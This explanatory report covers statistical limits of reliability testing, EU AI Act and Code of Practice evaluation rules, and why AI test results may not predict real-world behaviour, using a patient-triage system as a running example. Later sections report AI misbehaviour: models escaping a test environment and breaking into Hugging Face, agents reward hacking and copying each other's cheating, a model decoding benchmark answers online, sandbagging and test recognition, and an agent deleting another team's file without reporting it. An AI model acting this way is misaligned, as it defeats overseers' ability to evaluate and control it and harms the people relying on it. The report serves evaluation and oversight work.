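If an earlier version of the triage system justified a b of 20,000, the company would need only 10,000 new tests to reach a limit of 1 in 10,000. Two thirds of the evidence would come from the earlier version, and how relevant that evidence is depends on how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

A good record with other products adds only limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If a development method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%, so the next product still has about an 8% chance of failing.

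Priors therefore help most with modest claims. A 1,000-hour test adds almost no support to the claim that a system will typically run a million hours before failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that to accept such a claim after the test, an observer would essentially have to believe it beforehand.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) deals with experts who are confident but not certain that a claim about a system is true. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the triage system fails on at most 1 message in 10,000, and has no opinion about how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, the system would fail on every message if the claim were wrong, so the chance of failure on the next message could be as high as 1.01%, about a hundred times the claimed rate. A few successful tests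 would rule out that extreme case, but the expert's remaining doubt can still add more to the chance of failure than the claimed rate does.

### Harder tests, simulation and proof

Testers can look for failures where they expect them, for example by writing messages full of medical slang. This is a good way to find faults, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from the results unless they know how common such messages are. Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will bear normal traffic. Software has no general equivalent of weight, because its failures often come from unusual combinations of ordinary inputs. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress tests of software mainly as an aid to finding faults.

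But if the company knows how common a group of messages is, it can concentrate its tests there and still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Only urgent messages can produce a failure as the company defines it, and they make up 2% of the total. A random sample of 30,000 messages contains about 600 urgent ones, and the other 29,400 add no evidence about missed emergencies. If the company instead draws 600 urgent messages at random from past cases and the system handles all of them correctly, the upper limit is 3/600, or 1 in 200 urgent messages. With 4,000 urgent messages a year, that is again 20 failures. The company then has far fewer messages to grade, provided that hospital records or a similar source can identify the urgent cases without favouring the obvious ones.

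Simulation can supply more cases than any archive. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about situations too rare to wait for on the road. However, the study covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot measure how often the software would cause new kinds of crash.

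Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts about such tests concern the test environment and the method for judging the answers. The triage company could have a language model write a million messages about known illnesses, so the company would know the correct urgency of each one in advance. If the test found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only for patients who write the way the language model does.

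Mathematical proof avoids sampling. Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on it because a proof may contain a mistake, although better tools can reduce that risk, and because it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The triage company could prove that its timer moves every message to the top of the queue after 20 minutes, because it can state that property exactly. But it has no formal definition of an urgent message, so it cannot prove that the model recognises one.

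Because each method has limits, Littlewood and Strigini prefer designs that do not require extreme reliability from software. They mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protective systems.

### Staged release

A company can collect more evidence by releasing its product in stages. The triage company could start with a trial in which the system ranks every incoming message but nurses still work in order of arrival. Mistakes in the ranking would then harm nobody, and the company would collect 30,000 realistic tests in about 55 days.

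If there are no failures, the company could let the system control the queue for 10,000 messages. If the failure rate were at the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, this stage would cause about one failure on average. If no failures occur, and the system and its users have not changed, the total of 40,000 messages without a failure lowers the limit to about 1 in 13,000. After a further 200,000 messages without a failure, the limit would be 1 in 80,000. To justify that figure before release, the company would have needed 240,000 graded tests, eight times as many as for its original claim.

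Staged release uses messages from actual users, although the first customers may not be typical of later ones. Its main drawback is that patients bear the risk while the company learns. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could accept less stringent requirements when a system first enters use, but they regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk. The company should not claim that its tests have settled that decision.

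The reliability of the evidence also depends on follow-up. A patient who waits too long may go to a hospital and never report the delay, so the emergency service has to compare the rankings with later diagnoses. The company should decide beforehand how many failures would stop the expansion.

Developers who release a product in stages must still judge whether it is ready before the first stage. Waymo uses an assurance case, which it calls a safety case, to approve each software release, and later uses its crash statistics to check whether the approval process works.

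### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed. When a language model picks at random among likely outputs, testers can also estimate how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses these estimates to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test.

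The elicitation probability is the probability that a given query makes the model behave in an unwanted way. For example, a query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Small probabilities add up when many people use a model. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The method is based on how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this trend, which Jones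 and colleagues estimate from the ten highest values in the test.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to obtain information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from two Claude models and the corresponding base models. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test values instead of only the highest ones.

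| | Method based on the ten highest values | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of any harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, so some of the others must have been off by much more than a factor of 50. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% were within a factor of ten. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even large relative errors were small in absolute terms. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which risks to investigate, but they are too imprecise to certify a low failure rate.

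In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tested whether assigning a model a role, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions and may act differently in real tasks.

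The triage company could apply the method without extra work for its doctors, since the correct answer for each message stays the same across runs. It could run the model several hundred times on each of its 600 urgent messages and record how often the model ranks each one too low. If the model fails on the worst messages in 1% of runs, the company has a warning that a test with one run per message would probably have missed.

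However, the forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested messages. A message with a hidden instruction might cause a failure every time, even though no ordinary message comes close to causing one, and the test would not reveal this. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas popular models receive billions. They expect the method to work at that scale but have not tested it.

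They also suggest using it after release, when a developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and forecast how long the model can stay in use at low risk. This would suit a staged release, because the forecasts would use current queries and the developer could compare each forecast with what happens at the next stage.

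## What European rules require before release

If the triage system handles 600 randomly chosen urgent messages without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 1 in 200. Whether that is good enough to sell the system in the EU is a legal question. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, and Article 55 requires evaluation of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both articles leave the most important numbers to the provider.

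### Testing under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks for as long as the product is in use. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, reduces them, and repeats the process when new information comes in. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, tests must help the provider find the most suitable measures against these risks. They must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements, including those of Article 15. Providers can test at any stage of development but must test before the system goes on the market.

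The tests need "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and the provider chooses both. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, so the term has at least two readings. Suppose the triage company sets its limit at 1 missed message in 200 and tests 600 urgent ones. The system can miss three and still pass if the limit applies to the test result, but it can't miss any if the company must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. Three misses in 600 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 77, which would mean 52 missed emergencies a year instead of the 20 expected at the limit.

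Article 9 requires thresholds to be "prior defined", but it also lets a provider repeat a failed test, as AESIA's procedure does, and it does not forbid setting a new threshold for the next attempt.

Article 9 allows some risk to remain. The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards against those it can't eliminate, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer. It then has to judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable, and whether the total is. The Act gives no figure for either judgment. If the triage company finds five hazards and accepts ten missed emergencies a year from each, it still has to decide whether a total of 50 is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to improve the system or abandon it.

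The Omnibus did not change Article 9, but it allows exceptions to it. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as particular duties in the Act, and it may limit those duties accordingly. This power covers Articles 9 to 15, among others. If the Commission uses it for medical devices, the medical-device rules could replace parts of Article 9 for a triage system.

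### Records and declarations

Before release, the provider must compile technical documentation that describes the tests, the data and the metrics. The documentation includes all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so it also covers failed tests. The provider must keep it for ten years after the product goes on the market. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form.

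Authorities can demand the file, but customers have no general right to see it. Providers of Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database. Most entries are public and include the instructions for use, which give the declared accuracy, but they don't include how many attempts the provider needed to pass its own test.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, providers assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing). Otherwise, a notified body must carry out the assessment.

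Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps this option, but only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As of late 2026, there was no harmonised standard for robustness, so no manufacturer could use the option through standards alone.

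An outsider has to check the triage company's tests before launch only if its product is a medical device, even though the system, the patients and the possible harm are the same either way. Medical-device law generally requires a notified body for software that informs decisions about treatment. That body can ask the company to justify its limit of 1 in 200, which is an advantage over self-assessment, but the Act gives no figure to compare the limit with.

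A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A company whose system learns from new messages should therefore describe in advance what may change and how it will test the result.

### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 60 lets providers test an unfinished product on real cases before release. It originally covered only Annex III systems, and the Omnibus extended it to most Annex I products, including medical devices. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Participants must give informed consent,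 except in some law-enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must supervise the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Tests of medical devices must also follow the rules on clinical studies.

A silent trial, in which nurses still work in order of arrival, would easily meet the condition on outputs, but the consent requirement would be harder to meet. About 100,000 messages arrive in six months, including 2,000 urgent ones. Suppose half of all senders agree to take part, but only a quarter of those with an urgent problem do, because people in severe pain are less likely to read consent forms. The company would then have 500 urgent messages, fewer than the 600 it needs, and they would come disproportionately from patients who were well enough to agree.

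Providers can also test in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have at least one by 2 August 2027. For cars, aircraft and machinery, a new Article 60a lets member states set up their own schemes for real-world tests. Its mandatory conditions do not include the requirement that outputs be reversible, presumably because physical actions such as braking cannot be undone.

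### Monitoring and penalties for high-risk systems

After release, the provider has to monitor the system's performance according to a plan that is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for this plan, but under the Omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Medical devices mostly have their own reporting rules.

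A company that breaches the high-risk requirements can be ordered to withdraw its system and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and mid-sized companies, so a triage company with a turnover of €20 million would risk a fine of at most €600,000. The authority would have to show that a lax threshold did not suit the product's purpose before it could fine the company for it.

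National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many were not ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their central contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The AI Office is responsible when the same company developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions that include Annex I products. It can inspect offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies.

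### A test plan for the triage system

The company's plan might look like this.

| Subject | The company's choice | What the law says |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | At most 1 in 200 below tenth in the queue, at 95% confidence: 600 urgent messages, no failure | Threshold set beforehand and suited to the purpose; number open |
| Children | At most 1 in 100: 300 urgent messages about children, no failure | Provider must consider effects on under-18s; number open |
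| Misspelt messages | At most 1 in 100: 300 heavily misspelt urgent messages, no failure | "As resilient as possible"; number open |
| False alarms | At most 5% of 2,000 non-urgent messages | "Appropriate" accuracy; number open |
| Hidden instructions | Three testers attack the system for two weeks; repairs and a new test after each success | Measures suited to the risk; staff and time open |
| Backup | The timer moves 1,000 out of 1,000 simulated overdue messages to the top | Backups suggested; number open |
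| Real-world trial | Silent ranking for six months, with consent | Six months, with one extension of up to six |
| Records | All test reports, including failures | Signed and dated; kept for ten years |

The law sets no numbers except time limits. The company has to justify any other limits it sets, and a comparison with the old way of working would help. Suppose 1 in 40 urgent patients, or 100 a year, waited too long when nurses answered messages in order of arrival. A limit of 1 in 200 would then be a clear improvement. Article 9 does not require such a comparison, and a company could also defend a limit of 1 in 100 by pointing out that nurses still read every message.

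The plan is stricter than it looks. A system that misses only 1 in 1,000 urgent messages in every group would have a 55% chance of passing the main test and only a 30% chance of passing all of the first three tests. Using larger samples and allowing a few failures would make such a system more likely to pass. Setting looser limits would be cheaper, though, and Article 9 does little to discourage it.

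### Evaluating the most capable models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to find out whether their models could contribute to large-scale harm, regardless of how well the models do their ordinary work. Providers must evaluate the models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. According to the recitals, they should do this in particular before a model's first release.

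In the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before release. This assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

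For each of these risks, the provider defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. It decides which level of risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria. By the release date, it must send the AI Office a report with its reasons for release, all relevant results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days after that date, but it must still send an interim report with its reasons by the release date.

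### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 hacking tasks, but 4 of those 10 were in its training data. Excluding those four, it solves 6 of 16, so its score falls from 50% to 38%. Other threats to internal validity include small samples and graders who know which answer they are supposed to prefer.

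An evaluation has external validity if its results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from real conditions. An evaluation is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. To check this, they may need material that providers usually keep secret. The Code accepts secure disclosure to the AI Office as one way to demonstrate reproducibility.

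The evaluators must also bring out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation. A model looks safe when it does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so a weak evaluation favours the provider. The Code therefore requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and to give the model the tools it will have in use. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Evaluators must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

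Evaluation teams need expertise in both testing and the risk in question, for example from three years of relevant work. They also need adequate staff, computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix software errors that lower the scores. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's reasoning and internal calculations, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible.

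The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. That is four weeks to design or adapt the evaluation, remove errors, run it and analyse the results. A provider that allows only ten days does not automatically break the Code, but it would have to explain why ten were enough. The Code does not specify how finished the model must be when the 20 days begin. If training continues during that period, the evaluators may spend most of their time on a version that differs from the one customers get.

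As well as its own team, the provider must use qualified external evaluators who are financially independent of it and free from its control. The same rules entitle them to adequate access, information and time, so the 20-day benchmark applies to them too.

### Exemptions from outside evaluation

A provider does not need external evaluators if it searches early and finds none who are qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The provider must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

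The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a particular risk. The earlier model qualifies as a reference if it went through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, or if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways to cause harm, must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and must have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. The provider may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

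Skipping outside evaluation is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because repeating the whole exercise would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But small gains can add up. Suppose a reference model scores 60% on a benchmark, and each of ten successors scores one point more than the last. If every successor completes the rest of the assessment, it can become the reference for the next one, and the tenth will score 70% without any outside evaluation. The provider would have to argue each time that the risk had not materially increased, and the AI Office could object, but the Code contains no explicit limit on such a chain.

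If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the missing parts of the assessment. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless there are other reasons to withdraw it.

### Signatories and enforcement

According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. Companies that have not signed are still bound by Article 55 if their models pose systemic risk, and they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

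Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. Stan also reported, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), that the evaluation unit had only 36 people available to check developers' evaluations when the powers took effect.

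The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

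In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, but in July the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for models.

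In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described such incidents as the first test of enforcement. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, and the changes each company had made to its safety practices. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers call on the Commission to go further and use its own evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories object that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. The enforcement steps reported up to late November were all requests for information. That is a normal start for an authority with four months of experience, but it does not yet show whether the Commission would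 stop a release.

### Should the law set required levels?

Critics can object that these rules govern procedure and leave the required performance open. There is good evidence that they govern procedure. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters sorted by main content. Only 27 directly addressed risks specific to AI, while 40 prescribed a process and 20 required documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were about process. The raters came from one institution and agreed least on which requirements address AI risks, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a different panel would be unlikely to find that Article 9 mainly sets performance levels.

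The law regulates performance as well as procedure. Six of the eight requirements in Article 15 address AI risks, and a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness whatever its own test plan allows. If one triage company accepts 20 missed emergencies a year and a competitor accepts 200, an authority could find the second system inadequate even if its file is complete. It could cite the first company's declared accuracy as evidence of what is technically possible. This comparison is possible only after a better product has appeared, so it does not help patients who used the worse one before then.

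Defenders of the rules reply that a fixed level would suit few products. An error rate of 1 in 200 might be excellent for marking essays, but at an airport gate that checks 10 million faces a year, it would mean 50,000 mistakes annually. Schnitzer and colleagues also point out that legislation can't keep up with the changing state of the art.

This is a convincing argument against one number for all high-risk systems, but it does not rule out a number for one kind of product, like the 32-millimetre cylinder for toys. It also does not explain why the law leaves the quality of the evidence open. Whatever threshold a provider had chosen, it could state its error rate as an upper limit at 95% confidence and disclose how many attempts it needed. The triage company with three misses in 600 would then have to declare a limit of 1 in 77 instead of a rate of 1 in 200. A provider with only 100 test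 cases could not claim a limit below 3 in 100, and its customers would know that the small number of cases was the reason.

Nobody yet knows how to convert a general-purpose model's score on, say, a biology test into a probability of harm, so a common limit on scores could ban a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. This is a better reason to let each company define its own acceptable level of risk than product diversity, because a few companies sell similar models and the Code already names the same four risks for all of them. The Code does at least require each provider to set its criteria in writing and justify them to the AI Office, which can then compare them across companies.

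## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A company that has tested its product wants to conclude from "it passed" that "it will work". For the triage system, this conclusion depends on five premises:

- The test cases resemble real use.
- The test material was not in the training data.
- The company releases the version it tested.
- The testers drew out what the system can do.
- The system behaves the same way in a test as in use.

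If all five premises are true, the test has external validity, which the Code of Practice requires of model evaluations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies similar criteria to research on AI agents, including realistic conditions and a check on whether recognising the test could affect the results. If a premise is false, the system may still work, but the test is weaker evidence that it will. If a company is 90% sure of each premise and its doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true.

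The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

### How closely tests resemble real use

Medical advice is a good case because researchers have tested the same models with and without users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

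The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. They collected 600 answers per group and also gave the cases directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

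The control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, and only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

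Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics, but the scores were largely unrelated to the results with people. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The tested models did better with simulated patients than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

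The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the 34.5% is weak evidence about current products. The participants were also acting, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The finding that exams and simulated patients did not predict the results is more likely to hold for newer models, because neither test measures what real people leave out.

The triage company avoids part of this problem by testing on messages from real patients, but its doctors grade only what a message contains. Suppose one in ten urgent patients leaves out the decisive symptom, and the system ranks half of those messages too low. It would then miss 200 of the 4,000 urgent patients a year. The doctors would have graded most of those messages as harmless too, so only later diagnoses would reveal the failures.

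*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a mistake it calls "proxy displacement", treating a convenient score as a measure of something more complex without evidence, such as using an exam score to represent the quality of medical advice. The paper also warns against averages that hide failures in small groups, and against mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability.

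Releasing a system can make even a realistic test outdated. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users may change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. If patients learn that "chest pain" moves them up the queue, more of them will write it, and a test on messages from before the launch cannot show how the system will handle that change.

AI agents may also behave differently in groups than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents could cheat by passing an automated check without properly doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour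 cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A developer that tested these agents one at a time could therefore have reported a low cheating rate and then seen a high one in use. The exact figures depend on the setup. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

### Test material in the training data

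If a model has seen the test questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A similar problem arises when an agent looks up the answers during the test. NIST examined records of agents working on the 40 tasks of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases, o3 in one, and the other models in none. It also examined SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix old bugs in open-source software. Newer versions of that software already contain the fixes, so an agent with internet access can copy them.

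Blocking known answer pages may not stop a model from looking up test answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI safety organisation MIRI, reports that Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

Four cases on Cybench would change the scores little, and NIST could find them because web searches appear in the test record. The record doesn't show whether a model learned an answer during training. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping their questions private, as the security company Gray Swan does for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results.

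The triage company's test messages have never been public, but they can still leak into its training data. Some patients write several times about the same illness. If the company sorts messages at random into training and test sets, a patient's messages may end up in both. Suppose 150 of the 600 urgent test messages come from patients who also have messages about the same illness in the training set. If the system handles all 600 correctly, only 450 are good evidence about new patients. The upper limit on missed emergencies is then 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 200, or about 27 a year instead of 20. The company can avoid this by keeping all of each patient's messages in one set.

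A clean benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report* criticises multiple-choice tests in particular, because models can often find the right answer through shortcuts.

### The tested version and the released version

Developers often change a product after its main tests, both before and after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models, so rerunning the benchmarks would not have revealed the change. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-known case of a change in tone that caused problems after release.

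Changing a setting can affect a model's behaviour as much as further training. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested how well 15 models resisted attacks spread over several messages. For one model, the attackers' success rate was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off, with everything else unchanged. Cisco sells security products, and the effect may be smaller in other models. Still, a company that tests with reasoning on and then switches it off to save money has tested a different configuration from the one its customers use.

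If the triage company builds on another provider's model, that provider may replace the model at any time. The company should therefore require a fixed version in its contract and rerun its tests before each change. Rerunning the tests on the 600 urgent messages takes little work because the doctors have already graded them. If the new version also sends patients a reply, the company needs new tests, since the old grades cover only the ranking.

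### Drawing out what a system can do

Testing for dangerous abilities with too few attempts can make a model look safer than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, gave the model ten long hacking scenarios. The model succeeded in 59% of runs on average, but at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. A tester who ran each scenario once would expect about six successes and might conclude that the other four were beyond the model.

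According to the *International AI Safety Report*, red-teaming results can also change with the composition of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. Failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

Whether a test finds a weakness depends partly on who does the testing. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, 4,508 people attacked 26 models, and only 1,179 of them (26%) got past a model's safeguards at least once. If each of the triage company's three testers had the same chance of success, all three would fail about 40% of the time, even though the weaknesses existed. Professionals with two weeks would probably do better than the average competitor, since many competitors may have tried only briefly. But the company should still ask what its testers have found in other products before it treats their failure as evidence that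 its own product is robust.

### Models that recognise a test

The last premise is that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models had become better at telling tests from real use and more likely to exploit loopholes in tests. It warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Researchers have also observed models sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in experiments.

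A model's ability to recognise tests would matter most when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test. Testers would measure a rate of 1% if it recognised four tests out of five, and zero if it recognised them all, however many runs they added. Tests could also overstate the rate, since a model might break more rules in an exercise with no real consequences.

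Anthropic lets a bad result from its audits change its view of the risk in use only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in a real deployment and the model behaved in the audit as it would outside one. Anthropic found signs in some runs that the model recognised it was being tested, so it chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test. It admits that this is far from sufficient, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

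The silent trial of the triage system largely avoids this problem. The messages come from real patients through the real form, so little distinguishes the trial from ordinary use.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan opened its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

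Gray Swan tested 20 released models and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

The difference between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. The order among the best models is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or always in the same one.

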